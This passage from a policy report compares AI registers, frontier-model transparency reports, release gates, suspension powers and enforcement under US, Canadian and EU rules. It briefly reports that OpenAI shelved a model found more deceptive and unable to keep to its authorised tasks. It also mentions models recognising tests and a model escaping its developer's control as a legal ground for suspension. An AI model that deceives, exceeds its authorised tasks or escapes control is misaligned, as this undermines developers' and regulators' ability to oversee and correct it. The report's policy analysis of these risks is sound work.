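| How to appeal | 1 (United States) |

A family refused housing benefit could learn from most registers what kind of software the agency has, but not how to challenge the software's result.

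The American inventory had 21 of the 23 fields, and agencies filled in an average of 55% of them, while Argentina, with only 5 fields, filled in all of them. The American inventory is still more informative, with about 12 answers to Argentina's 5, so a regulator shouldn't cut questions just to raise its completion rate. The UK's 133 records were almost completely filled in, but that doesn't show that the answers are accurate.

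Many registers also lack a reliable way to tell whether two entries describe the same system. The Dutch national register had 1,507 entries, and an EU-wide inventory had 168 Dutch entries. Das and Guha could confirm only nine matches between the two. The true overlap may be larger, because the two sources can use different names for the same system.

In Germany, Peljto and colleagues turned a 2025 proposal for a national register into a checklist and applied it to two existing platforms. One, run for the federal administration, grew from 46 working systems in January 2025 to 115 in May 2026. Its form has fields for the results of a data protection impact assessment, but these were blank for every system the researchers analysed, with no reason given. The other platform, which promotes AI research and business, had 1,305 projects and no such fields.

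A blank field is better than no field, because readers can see that something is absent and ask about it. But a blank may mean that the agency didn't need an assessment, never did one, or did one and kept it private, so the form should make the agency say which.

Peljto and colleagues also describe earlier research on Dutch registers, which found that only 5% of entries included a fundamental rights assessment. Watchdogs found the information of limited use, but filling in the form made civil servants consider whether a system was justified and what law allowed it. A register can therefore improve an agency's decisions even if few outsiders read it.

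### Three years of American inventories

US agencies have published yearly AI inventories under changing rules, so the inventories are a good test of whether standard reports stay comparable. The inventory grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 2,133 in 2024 and 3,611 in 2025, while the number of fields rose from 10 to 62 and then fell to 36. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) takes its title from the palimpsest, a manuscript scraped and written over.

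The researchers first had to work out which entries described the same system. The 2024 file had no identification numbers, and 704 entries in 2025 also lacked them. The researchers linked some entries through exact matches of numbers and titles. For the rest, they used software to find pairs with similar titles and descriptions, and a researcher checked the most likely ones. This gave 1,332 matches between 2024 and 2025. A permanent number for each system would have made this work unnecessary.

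Some answers became more complete. The share of entries that named an AI technique rose from 44% in 2023 to 99% in 2025, after a fixed menu replaced a free-text box. But the answers also became less detailed, since an agency that might once have named a particular kind of neural network could now just tick "computer vision".

Reclassifying uses removed more important information. Of 272 matched uses that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 44 were no longer "high-impact" in 2025, so agencies no longer had to answer questions about impact assessments, monitoring and appeals for them. Agencies had to justify labelling a use "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact", but not moving it straight to "not high-impact". They made the second change in 28 cases and gave no reason in 18 of them. The Justice Department used the same sentence to justify all 32 of its entries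 that required a justification.

Agencies also applied the same definition differently. Two offices in the Justice Department listed PATTERN, a tool that estimates whether prisoners will reoffend, but only one classed it as high-impact.

Other information disappeared when agencies updated their answers. In 2024, the Department of Veterans Affairs listed the data behind its Care Assessment Needs Score, including patients' medical conditions and laboratory results, and named race or ethnicity among the model's inputs. In 2025, it left these questions blank. Nothing indicates that the system had changed, but someone who downloaded only the newer file would know less about it. The newer file dates from April 2026, and the department has since completed its risk-management answers for most uses.

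Das and colleagues recommend permanent identification numbers, a log of changes to both questions and answers, a reason for every change of category, and separate codes for different kinds of missing answers. All four would suit frontier models, which developers rename, update and withdraw much faster than government departments replace their software.

### Learning from many reports at once

A regulator that has many reports can look for problems that are not visible in any single one. Under the DSA, the European Board for Digital Services does this and must publish a yearly overview of the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks and best practices for reducing them. It published its first overview in November 2025 and its second in July 2026.

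For the second, the European Board for Digital Services (2026) used the published risk reports of 25 platforms and search engines, their audits and content moderation data, and submissions from more than 30 outside organisations. It included risks that companies had missed if several independent experts had identified them. It also grouped some countermeasures by type of service, so that a marketplace can find measures meant for marketplaces.

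The overview is still mostly a catalogue of measures that "some providers" mentioned, typically without naming the providers or giving evidence that the measures work. The Board expressly declines to identify any practice as best, or even good, and leaves that for future editions. The overview quotes Temu's 2025 risk assessment as an illustration and notes elsewhere that the European Commission found Temu had failed to assess its risks properly. A reader can't tell whether the quoted passage comes from a better assessment or another poor one.

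Watolla had made similar objections to the first overview in April 2026. Readers couldn't trace its claims to particular sources, compare how common a risk was on different services or in different countries, or learn which countermeasures worked. The second edition has a dated list of studies in its annex but doesn't address most of these objections.

Watolla also criticises the Board for covering only risks that had already materialised. This seems mistaken, because in the sentence Watolla quotes, the Board says that it does *not* present an overview of such risks. The second edition makes the distinction clearer by separating the risk of harm from harm that has occurred.

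The Board has some reason to be careful, since praising a platform's safeguards could complicate a later case against that platform. But it could publish counts without judging any platform. For example, it could report that 14 of 25 services switch off autoplay for children by default, if the law required all 25 to answer that question.

The proposed FRONTIER Act would start with a narrower overview. From January 2028, the Commerce Department official in charge would send Congress and the president yearly totals of serious safety incidents, without naming the developers. That overview should also compare the model reports, showing which dangers each developer tested for, how much effort it put into testing and what it left out. Since developers would already have published most of this, the official could name them. Anonymity wouldn't protect them much, because readers can often guess which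 of half a dozen companies a figure describes.

### What frontier reports contain

The bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives lists 11 items for a transparency report, most of them close to what California's SB 53 requires. The Model Report under the EU's code of practice includes more information about the risk assessment.

| Content | FRONTIER Act (proposed) | California's SB 53 | EU Model Report |
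|---|---|---|---|
| A way to contact the developer, release date, languages, types of output | Yes | Yes | Not the focus; a separate form covers technical facts |
| Intended uses; general restrictions | Yes | Yes | How the developer expects people to use the model |
| What has changed in a modified model | Yes | No separate item | A log of changes in each update |
| Risk assessments and their results | Yes, if made under the developer's framework | Summaries, from large developers | Yes, in detail |
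| Part played by outsiders | Yes | Yes, from large developers | Yes, with outside evaluators' available reports |
| Other steps taken under the framework | Yes | Yes, from large developers | Covered by the description of safeguards |
| How testers ran and scored the tests, and how they drew out the model's abilities | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |
| Reasons for releasing the model | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |
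| Who receives the full text | The government | No one automatically | The AI Office |

The bill would require a machine-readable format, which is an improvement on the other two, but developers' answers could still be impossible to compare. If one developer enters "cyber risk: moderate" and another "6 of 20 attempts succeeded", software can't rank them. The drafting is also unclear, since the clause requires machine-readable "summaries" while the list above it includes each assessment and its results. A future version should require the Commerce Department to define the fields by a fixed date, instead of just allowing it to prescribe formats.

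### Fields for comparing two models

Suppose two developers each test whether their model can break into the same simulated company network. Model A succeeds in 6 of 20 attempts and model B in 2 of 20. A headline might call A three times as dangerous. The developers' full records, however, look like this:

| Field | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 6 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Plausible range for the true rate (95% confidence) | 12–54% | 1–32% |
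| Limit on text read and written per attempt | 100 million tokens | 5 million tokens |
| Tools | Network scanner, code, notes between sessions | Code only |
| Safeguards during the test | Off | On |
| Effort to draw out abilities | Three weeks of work on instructions, plus extra training | None |
| Who ran the test | Outside evaluators | The developer |
| Signs that the model recognised the test | 4 attempts | Not checked |

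Model B might well do better than A under the same conditions. The ranges also overlap, so the scores alone would be weak evidence of a difference even if the tests had been identical. Neither American list specifically includes the facts in the lower six rows. Developers following the EU code are expected to report how the tests were run and how evaluators drew out the model's abilities, but each developer can describe this in its own words, and the public may never see it.

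These fields would also make it harder to mislead readers. The FRONTIER Act would forbid a developer from knowingly giving a false impression about anything the report must cover. A developer that tested a model half-heartedly and reported "no dangerous ability found" could dispute that it had misled anyone. If it had to state how much effort it put into testing, a false answer would be easier to prove.

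Das and Guha suggest that registers combine a small fixed core with separate modules. This would suit frontier models better than one long universal form, because a biology test needs different fields from a cyber test. The core could contain the developer, a permanent number for the model and its exact version, the dates of testing and release, and a link to the previous report. Each severe risk would have its own module. Developers would also need space for free text to describe dangers that nobody anticipated.

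When the regulator replaces a test, it could require developers to run both the old and the new one for a while. Otherwise, it might be unclear whether a drop in a model's score from 40% to 15% reflects a safer model or a harder test.

The model number would also help agencies. Peljto and colleagues point out that the two most developed European register standards, the Dutch government's and one that nine cities created together, have no field for attaching a developer's technical documentation. If our welfare agency's entry gave the number and version of the model behind its software, a caseworker could look up the developer's tests. If the developer later found that the model misread handwritten rent receipts, officials could search the register for every agency that used it.

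### Publishing without helping attackers

Some details would be dangerous to publish. A report could show attackers which instructions got past a model's safeguards, or which step in making a pathogen the model explained best. Publishing the test tasks could also ruin the tests. But a company can also cite these risks to justify withholding an embarrassing result.

The FRONTIER Act would let developers redact a published report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or their methods of preventing risk, or to comply with other laws. They would have to describe and justify each redaction in the published version, keep the redacted text for at least five years and send the government a full copy. The DSA already similarly requires platforms to give regulators the complete report and their reasons for any removals. California's law also requires developers to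 justify redactions and keep the redacted text for five years, but not to send the state the full report.

A full copy for the government is the most important of these safeguards, because it lets an official check whether security was the reason for removing a paragraph. This works only if someone reads the copies and can order publication of text that a developer had no good reason to remove. The bill would let the Commerce Department set standards for justifications, but would not require it to. The bill is also inconsistent about audit reports. One clause would have the developer send the government a redacted version, while the general rule on redactions would entitle the government to the full one.

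Standard fields would make redactions easier to judge. A developer that withheld an answer would leave the field in place and mark it as withheld for security or as a trade secret, so that readers could see what was missing and count how often each company withheld answers. It would rarely need to withhold the number of attempts, the success rate or the limit on computing, because an attacker could not learn how to proceed from these. It could withhold the instructions that defeated a safeguard until it had fixed the weakness, and set a date for reviewing that decision.

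Secrecy can also cover a whole system. The EU AI Act puts high-risk systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control in a non-public part of its planned database. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer that supplied a model under confidentiality terms for security reasons delay its public report until the first release without such terms. The government would still have to receive the report by the time of the confidential release. If the model was sold only to defence customers, the public report might never be due. A yearly review could decide whether the developer still needed to keep the whole report secret or only some of its fields.

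## Deciding whether the system may be released

Under most rules now in force, the organisation that built or bought the system decides whether to release it once the report is finished. Some rules require approval from a higher authority, and others let a regulator object beforehand or suspend the system later. There are few well-documented cases of any of these rules stopping a system. Frontier developers also make their own release decisions, but two events in 2026 tested that arrangement. OpenAI shelved a model after its own safety tests, and the US government made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models.

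### Canada: approval by rank

A Canadian department needs more senior approval for systems at higher impact levels. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2023 text, Level I and II systems needed no approval. Level III systems needed approval from the deputy head, the department's top civil servant, and Level IV systems needed approval from the Treasury Board.

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme approve systems at the two lower levels. Before launch, departments would also send the Treasury Board's staff a summary of how the system met the rules. The government amended the directive in June 2025, partly to "strengthen senior-level accountability", and now instructs departments to approve their assessments, as the proposal did. The new approval rule therefore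 probably took effect in this or a similar form.

At Level III, our welfare agency's software would need the deputy head's approval. If the deduction for safeguards moved it to Level II, the official who runs the benefits programme could approve it under the proposal. That official may have commissioned the software to clear a backlog and is unlikely to refuse it. The decision is made outside the department only at Level IV, and very few systems score that high.

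No case of a deputy head or the Treasury Board refusing approval is widely known. This is only weak evidence that they approve everything, because a department that expected a refusal could drop or redesign its system without publishing an assessment. The government could show whether they do by publishing a yearly count of approvals, refusals and conditions.

### The GDPR: consulting the regulator first

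In the EU, the agency would also need a data protection impact assessment. If the risk to people remained high despite the agency's safeguards, Article 36 of the GDPR would require it to consult the data protection authority before processing the data. The authority has eight weeks to give written advice, or fourteen in a complicated case, and can suspend these deadlines while it waits for information. It can also ban the processing, and it can still intervene if it misses the deadline.

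This worked in one French case. In 2019, the region that includes Marseille and Nice planned to test facial recognition at the entrances of two high schools, and sent its impact assessment to the national authority. The authority replied that the plan was disproportionate, because the schools could check badges instead, and could not lawfully go ahead. The following year, a court annulled the region's decision to run the trial. The evidence is good because both the objection and the ruling are public.

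But the regulator depends on the organisation to admit that a high risk remains. In autumn 2018, a school in the Swedish town of Skellefteå used facial recognition to take attendance for 22 pupils without consulting the country's data protection authority, which fined the municipality in 2019. An agency that rates its remaining risk as "moderate" can also skip the consultation, and the regulator may never learn that the system exists.

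### US agencies: comply or switch it off

The OMB memorandum has a stricter default. An agency must "safely discontinue" any high-impact AI that lacks the minimum safeguards, and the deadline for existing uses passed on 3 April 2026.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard without the OMB's agreement if applying it would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must give written reasons, review the waiver every year and report it to the OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary. FedScoop found one waiver in use, for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Department of Energy had waived the independent review, although it had also classified the tool as not high-impact, which would have exempted it anyway.

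Several agencies reported that they had stopped using some of their AI:

| Agency | What it reported around the deadline | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | It had paused or ended every use that fell short | Which uses, and how many |
| Veterans Affairs | It had retired four high-impact uses or returned them to development | Whether missing safeguards were the reason |
| State | It had retired one high-impact pilot, though a spokesperson said it had decommissioned nothing | Whether the rule played any part |
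| NASA | It had removed uses that fell short | Why its one high-impact use remained without a completed independent review |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement | Whether it stopped using the system |

The rule probably did stop some systems, but the evidence comes almost entirely from the agencies, and nobody outside them has checked it. A default of "off" also depends on someone at the agency being willing to switch the system off. Das and colleagues found that the Department of Homeland Security was already using a résumé-screening tool while promising in its inventory that an impact assessment would identify the tool's potential impacts.

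### Platforms: launch first

Under the Digital Services Act, very large platforms assess a new feature themselves and can launch it without approval, though the European Commission may intervene afterwards. TikTok's withdrawal of its Lite rewards programme is the clearest case of a product that changed after such an intervention. The evidence is strong because the Commission made TikTok's commitment to withdraw the programme binding.

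### Who could stop a frontier model

A developer that follows the EU code of practice uses its own acceptance criteria to decide whether to release a model, and doesn't wait for the AI Office to reply. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine a developer that refuses.

OpenAI's blueprint for federal law, published on 2 June 2026, would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body within the Commerce Department, to evaluate frontier models before release. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) objects that CAISI could not block a release and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline.

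If CAISI had 30 days to test a model but needed 45, the developer could release it with a third of the testing unfinished. If CAISI finished on time and found that the model could help someone make a pathogen, the developer could still release it. The evaluation would have some value, because a company that ignored a government warning would have trouble defending itself in court. But Khan points out that the blueprint covers liability in a single principle and leaves the working standard to Congress.

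The other American proposals include a power to stop a model:

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | On what grounds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | Nobody, through the evaluation | None |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | The Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage, from a short list of causes |
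| Amodei's outline, November 2026 | The government | Risky training |

### How a suspension would work

Under the bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, normally after giving the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem. If the danger was too urgent for that, the order could come first. A provisional order that reached the developer on 1 March would lead to these dates:

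| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The order takes effect |
| 4 March | Last day to notify Congress, if the Secretary issued the order on the 1st |
| 11 March | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 10 April | Last day for the Secretary's decision, if the developer asked on the 11th |
| 15 April | The order lapses, unless a final order has replaced it |

A final order would need written findings and would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it by making new findings each time. The developer could challenge it in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. Until the final order was issued, the developer could challenge a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. The government could therefore shut down a model for six weeks before a judge considered whether the evidence was good enough.

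Some of the details are sensible. An order could apply to only some customers or uses, so the Secretary could cut off a model's access to hacking tools and leave the rest of the service running. An order would normally also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not release a near-copy under another name.

But the Secretary could use the emergency power only if the danger were very high. If a licensed verifier concluded that a model's risks outweighed its benefits, but not that a catastrophe was imminent, the Secretary could not use it. The verifier would recommend changes and the developer would have to respond to them, but the bill does not clearly require the developer to make them. A model could therefore stay on the market with safeguards the verifier had found inadequate, unless the release also broke the developer's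 own framework.

The meaning of "imminent" could also be disputed. If a model would help an amateur make a pathogen, but the work would take six months, a developer might argue that no attack was about to happen. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", so the Secretary could reply that the risk was present as soon as the public had the model. Congress should say which reading it intends, because the developer's reading would rule out action against many biological risks until very late.

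The Secretary may not know about a danger in time, either. The transparency report is not due until the day of release. A verifier that found an imminent risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours, but only the very largest developers would need a verifier. To prevent a dangerous release, a government needs the test results some weeks earlier.

### Anthropic's judge and Amodei's outline

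Anthropic's draft bill would give the final decision to a judge. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays a Politico report, the Commerce Department would ask the federal district court in Washington to suspend a model. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act's longer list includes chemical and nuclear weapons.

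Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. It also looks narrower than the framework Anthropic published in June. Under that framework, the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed testing, which is why Khan compares it to aviation safety testing. Under the draft, the government would have much less power because it would have to persuade a judge that a disaster is imminent. An Anthropic spokesperson nevertheless said that the draft represents the June proposals.

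Having a judge decide would make it harder for officials to shut down a company they disliked. It would also take longer, though judges already issue emergency orders within days or even hours in other kinds of cases. A harder problem is that the judge would have to weigh disputed test results, perhaps based on classified evidence, with little technical knowledge. The court could appoint its own expert to help.

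Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in the November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls for a government power to block risky training, along with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. He also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Blocking training would address a danger that a release decision misses, because a company can do a lot with a model it never sells. But officials would have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet, using forecasts and the results of its predecessors.

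### Two tests from 2026

In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

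This is good evidence that a developer's own assessment can stop a release, even when the delay costs money. The decision was also stricter than either bill would have produced. Neither the Commerce Secretary nor a judge could have stopped the release just because the model deceived users more often than its predecessor, since that doesn't necessarily create an imminent risk of killing 50 people. A government power limited to imminent catastrophe therefore can't replace a developer's own standards.

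The case doesn't show that developers can be trusted to decide alone. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and could have changed either. Outsiders heard about a model that failed, but they have no list of models that passed narrowly or of standards that a company relaxed. OpenAI also had a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, ready in November. The decision would have been much harder if the next model had been a year away and a rival had just released a better one.

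In the second test, in June, the US government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models. CNA reports that the suspension of the company's most advanced models lasted nearly three weeks. The government can therefore already take a frontier model out of use quickly, without any of the new bills.

However, export controls are a poor substitute for a release decision. They are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign countries and people, so officials can apply them without showing that a model could cause a catastrophe. US law also exempts decisions under the main export-control statute from most ordinary court review. Four months before the suspension, the Trump administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon. The ban doesn't prove that the suspension was political, but a process with published findings and an early hearing would make it easier to tell.

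The FRONTIER Act would improve on this only in part. It would bar other federal bodies, and even the president, from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through the Secretary's procedure. But an export-control order that cited foreign access instead might still be lawful. A three-week suspension could also begin and end under a provisional order, before the Secretary had to decide the developer's appeal. Requiring a first hearing within seven days would help.

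### The case for a binding gate

The best argument for letting someone outside the company block a release is that the company wouldn't bear the full cost of a disaster. Suppose releasing a model a month early would earn the company $300 million but carry a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the company should wait. But if it could pay at most $20 billion before going bankrupt, its own expected cost is $200 million, and the early release looks profitable. Concern for other people or for its reputation may hold the company back, but competition encourages it to release early.

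Some harms also can't be undone. A welfare agency can repay a family it wrongly refused, but it may not be able to restore the home the family lost. Nobody can recall a released pathogen, or model weights that thousands of people have copied. The power to suspend a model after release is useful against a danger that grows slowly, but suspension may come too late to prevent harms like these.

### Delay, bad tests and bad politics

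A gate would sometimes hold back safe models, perhaps more often than dangerous ones. If 10 out of 200 models were dangerous, and a test caught 90% of them but wrongly flagged 10% of the safe ones, the regulator would hold back 9 dangerous models and 19 safe ones, and let one dangerous model through. That could still be worthwhile if a retest cleared most of the safe models within a month, but it would not be if each of them lost a year, since people would also wait longer for better medical research or for tools that find security flaws before criminals do.

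The tests themselves are a bigger worry. Khan notes that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI systems' ability to improve themselves, and that OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop the methods with the companies it evaluates. That could give the companies too much influence over what counts as passing. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made a similar charge against Amodei's plan, calling it "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Release decisions should therefore depend first on tests for the dangers that testers can measure best, such as cyberattacks, and cover others as the tests improve. Until then, developers should have to explain how they assessed the other dangers.

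Regulators also need enough staff, but the number is manageable. Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories and suggests that the government could assess them itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new market of private assessors. If each laboratory released a major model every 110 days, the government would review about 17 a year. At eight weeks per review, three teams would be enough if releases were evenly spread, and five or six would allow for busy months. Hiring reviewers would be difficult because few people can do this work and the laboratories pay them very well.

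Political misuse is the hardest objection to answer, because officials who can stop a dangerous model could use the same power to punish a critic or help a favoured company. Published pass marks, written reasons and quick access to a judge would limit the danger but not remove it, since officials could still choose which company to investigate first.

### What happens when the deadline passes

Much of this disagreement is about what should happen if the regulator misses its deadline. OpenAI's blueprint lets the developer go ahead, so an agency too understaffed to answer in time could not stop a release. If a missed deadline counted as a refusal instead, an understaffed or hostile agency could block a model indefinitely without giving a reason.

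A better rule would depend on the test results. If outside testers confirmed that a model was clearly below every published danger threshold, the developer could release it after 30 days unless the regulator objected. A model near or above a threshold, or one with missing tests, would need explicit approval. The regulator could take one 30-day extension, after which it would have to approve the model or ask a judge to keep it off the market.

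Releasing a model's weights should always require explicit approval, because the developer can't take them back. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer could meanwhile give access to a few hundred vetted customers, such as hospitals and security firms. These customers would benefit sooner, and the regulator would have some evidence from real use before deciding whether to allow access for everyone else.

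## Updating and enforcing the assessment

A decision to release a model relies on an assessment of one version at one time, but the model and its users then change. Most regimes therefore require organisations to repeat the assessment, and some can punish those that don't. Getting companies to repeat an assessment has proved easier than getting them to act on it. Meta reported the same danger on its platforms in four yearly assessments, and the European Commission took until December 2026 to conclude provisionally that the company had handled it badly.

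### How an assessment goes out of date

Our welfare agency's assessment could become wrong within a year even if its software didn't change. If the government extended housing benefit to students, the software would start processing claims from people unlike any in its training data. If rents rose sharply, a wrongful refusal would be more likely to leave a family without a home.

Canadian departments must update their assessments on a schedule and after significant changes, but the Government of Canada's summary of the rule gives no interval. Only a new assessment can change a project's impact level, so an agency that delays one keeps its old level and duties. Software that belonged in Level III after the rule change for students could stay in Level II and go on refusing families without involving a caseworker. An expiry date would remove this incentive to delay. For example, a Level II rating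 could lapse after two years, and the system would count as Level III until the agency renewed the rating.

A schedule also has to be realistic. The Treasury Board's staff originally had to review the directive itself every six months, but their third review came about three years after the directive took effect. In that review, Bitar and colleagues proposed the current two-year interval.

A yearly assessment suits software that an agency replaces about every three years. If the assessment fell on the same date each year, it would predate the version in use about 17% of the time. Frontier developers release a major model roughly every 110 days, so on the same schedule their latest assessment would predate their newest model about 85% of the time.

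Frontier laws mostly avoid this problem by requiring a report with each release and each substantial modification, but someone has to decide which modifications are substantial. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature, that "necessitates" an assessment of catastrophic risk. The definition is circular, because a developer would consult it to find out whether a change needs an assessment. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write better criteria.

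Those criteria should require the developer to compare each version with the last one it fully assessed, because small updates can add up. Suppose a model breaks into a test network in 10% of attempts, and its developer updates it ten times in a year, adding three percentage points each time. No single update looks substantial, but by the end of the year the model succeeds in 40% of attempts.

A model can also become more dangerous without any update, because people find new ways around its safeguards or connect it to better tools. The bill covers this for very large developers through the verifier's seven-day report, and the developer would have to send the department a response within 21 days. Other developers would have no comparable duty, so their transparency reports could stay online long after they stopped being accurate.

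### Canada's unused penalties

Bitar and colleagues describe consequences for ignoring Canada's directive that range from extra training to financial penalties for individuals and limits on a department's authority. By the time of their review, in about 2022, the Treasury Board's staff had not disciplined anyone under the directive.

Compliance seemed poor from the start. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* relayed a Globe and Mail report that departments had submitted only one assessment, from the Treasury Board itself. The newspaper also reported that the Department of National Defence had not done an assessment for one of its systems.

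By about 2022, the public register held five assessments. Bitar and colleagues attributed the low number to the exemption for older systems, the pandemic, and possibly departments that had never heard of the directive. The first two explanations are reasonable, but if the third is right, the government had a binding rule for three years without making sure that the departments subject to it knew about it. Kaye counted 22 assessments by August 2024, so compliance has probably improved, though nobody outside the government can tell by how much.

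A more recent deadline, for existing systems to comply with the directive, passed on 24 June 2026, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposal for adapting American AI risk guidance to Canada. *SCITUS* doesn't specify which version of the directive applied, but the deadline came a year after the last amendments, so it probably covered the requirements those amendments added. The government does not appear to have published how many systems met the deadline.

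The Treasury Board also approves departments' spending, so it could release the money to run a system only after the department had published its assessment. This would be a better tool than punishing individual officials. The American rule that agencies must switch off high-impact AI that lacks the required safeguards is blunter, but an agency can avoid it by relabelling a system, so its effectiveness depends on how "high-impact" is defined.

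### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if it has arranged a bias audit and given the required notices, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). An independent auditor must have done the audit within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary.

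The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each group. If a tool recommends 30% of the men who apply and 15% of the women, the ratio for women is 0.5. The employer must publish this number, but *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that the law doesn't require the employer to do anything else about the disparity. Any protection for the women would have to come from other discrimination laws.

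The same paper notes that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. It cites Groves and colleagues, who counted only 19 published audits in the first six months after the law took effect in July 2023. That seems very low for a city of New York's size, but it can't be turned into a compliance rate because outsiders can't tell why an employer has no published audit. The employer may be breaking the law, may not use such software, or may have decided that its recruiters make the real decisions.

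The state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. Auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide. The comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", citing poor complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews (DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026)). The city's inspectors had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI, according to a copy of the comptroller's statement on the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Complaints can't fill this gap, because applicants can't complain about software they don't know was used.

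Fines start at $500 for a first violation, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026). The law counts each day of illegal use as a separate violation, so a year's use could in theory cost an employer several hundred thousand dollars. But even large fines have little effect if the city almost never finds a violation.

The city has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Better inspections should catch employers that plainly fall under the law and haven't done an audit, but they won't help with an employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.5 and keeps using the same tool.

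### The EU's slow cases

Large platforms can't avoid the Digital Services Act (DSA) in this way, because the Commission decides which of them the Act covers. The Commission can also fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. By June 2026, nearly three years after the first platforms had to start assessing their risks, it had imposed two fines, only one of which was for a bad assessment.

In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaching transparency duties. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) explains that X's paid blue checkmark misled users and its advertising archive was unreliable. X had also obstructed researchers' access to public data. The Commission did not rule on X's risk assessment, which the company's first auditor had criticised a year earlier.

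In May 2026, the European Commission fined Temu €200 million over its 2024 risk assessment. The Commission called the failure to assess risks properly a "particularly serious infringement", according to EUbusiness' *EU fines Temu EUR 200m for selling illegal products*. It had opened the case in October 2024 and issued preliminary findings in July 2025, so the case took about 19 months. A frontier AI developer would release about five major models in that time.

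The case against Meta has taken longer. The Commission opened proceedings in April 2024 and announced its preliminary findings on scam ads on 3 December 2026. According to Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), millions of these ads generated billions of impressions in the EU. Some used AI to imitate public figures who had supposedly profited from an investment. Meta's first four yearly assessments of Facebook and Instagram all identified the risk, but it remained largely unchanged. The Commission says Meta did not properly assess how likely the ads were to spread or how much damage they could do, and did too little to detect the fake accounts that posted them.

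If the Commission is right, Meta met the yearly deadline each time without solving the problem. A platform that reports the same serious risk two years in a row should have to explain what it tried, what effect that had, and what it will do differently. The regulator could then look first at the platforms with the weakest answers, instead of waiting for a fourth report.

Other cases are at earlier stages. In November 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had breached the DSA. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reported that month that the Commission had demanded changes to TikTok's main feed. In January the Commission opened a new investigation of X over the AI tool Grok, under the articles on risk assessment, mitigation and audits (eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services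 Act*). That case could show what the Commission expects of a platform that adds a powerful AI model to an existing service.

Procedure causes part of the delay. Meta can now read the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission must consult the European Board for Digital Services. These steps protect companies from a careless regulator, and a court might annul a decision that skipped them. But the DSA sets no deadline for finishing a case. Its standards are also vague, which makes a bad risk assessment harder to prove than a broken advertising archive. American officials condemned the fine on X, and political pressure may have slowed other cases, though that is hard to show.

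A settlement can help users sooner. Meta has promised to let them report illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, and has four months to do it, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*. The Commission will then close that case, more than a year after its preliminary findings.

The same article says that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay nearly $16.7 billion to settle a lawsuit by most US states, which had accused it of designing addictive features and concealing its own research on the harm. That is more than the maximum fine of about $13 billion that Meta faced under the DSA. A settlement doesn't prove the accusations, but it suggests that companies take enforcement seriously when the other side can obtain their internal documents.

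### Weak duties and weak enforcement

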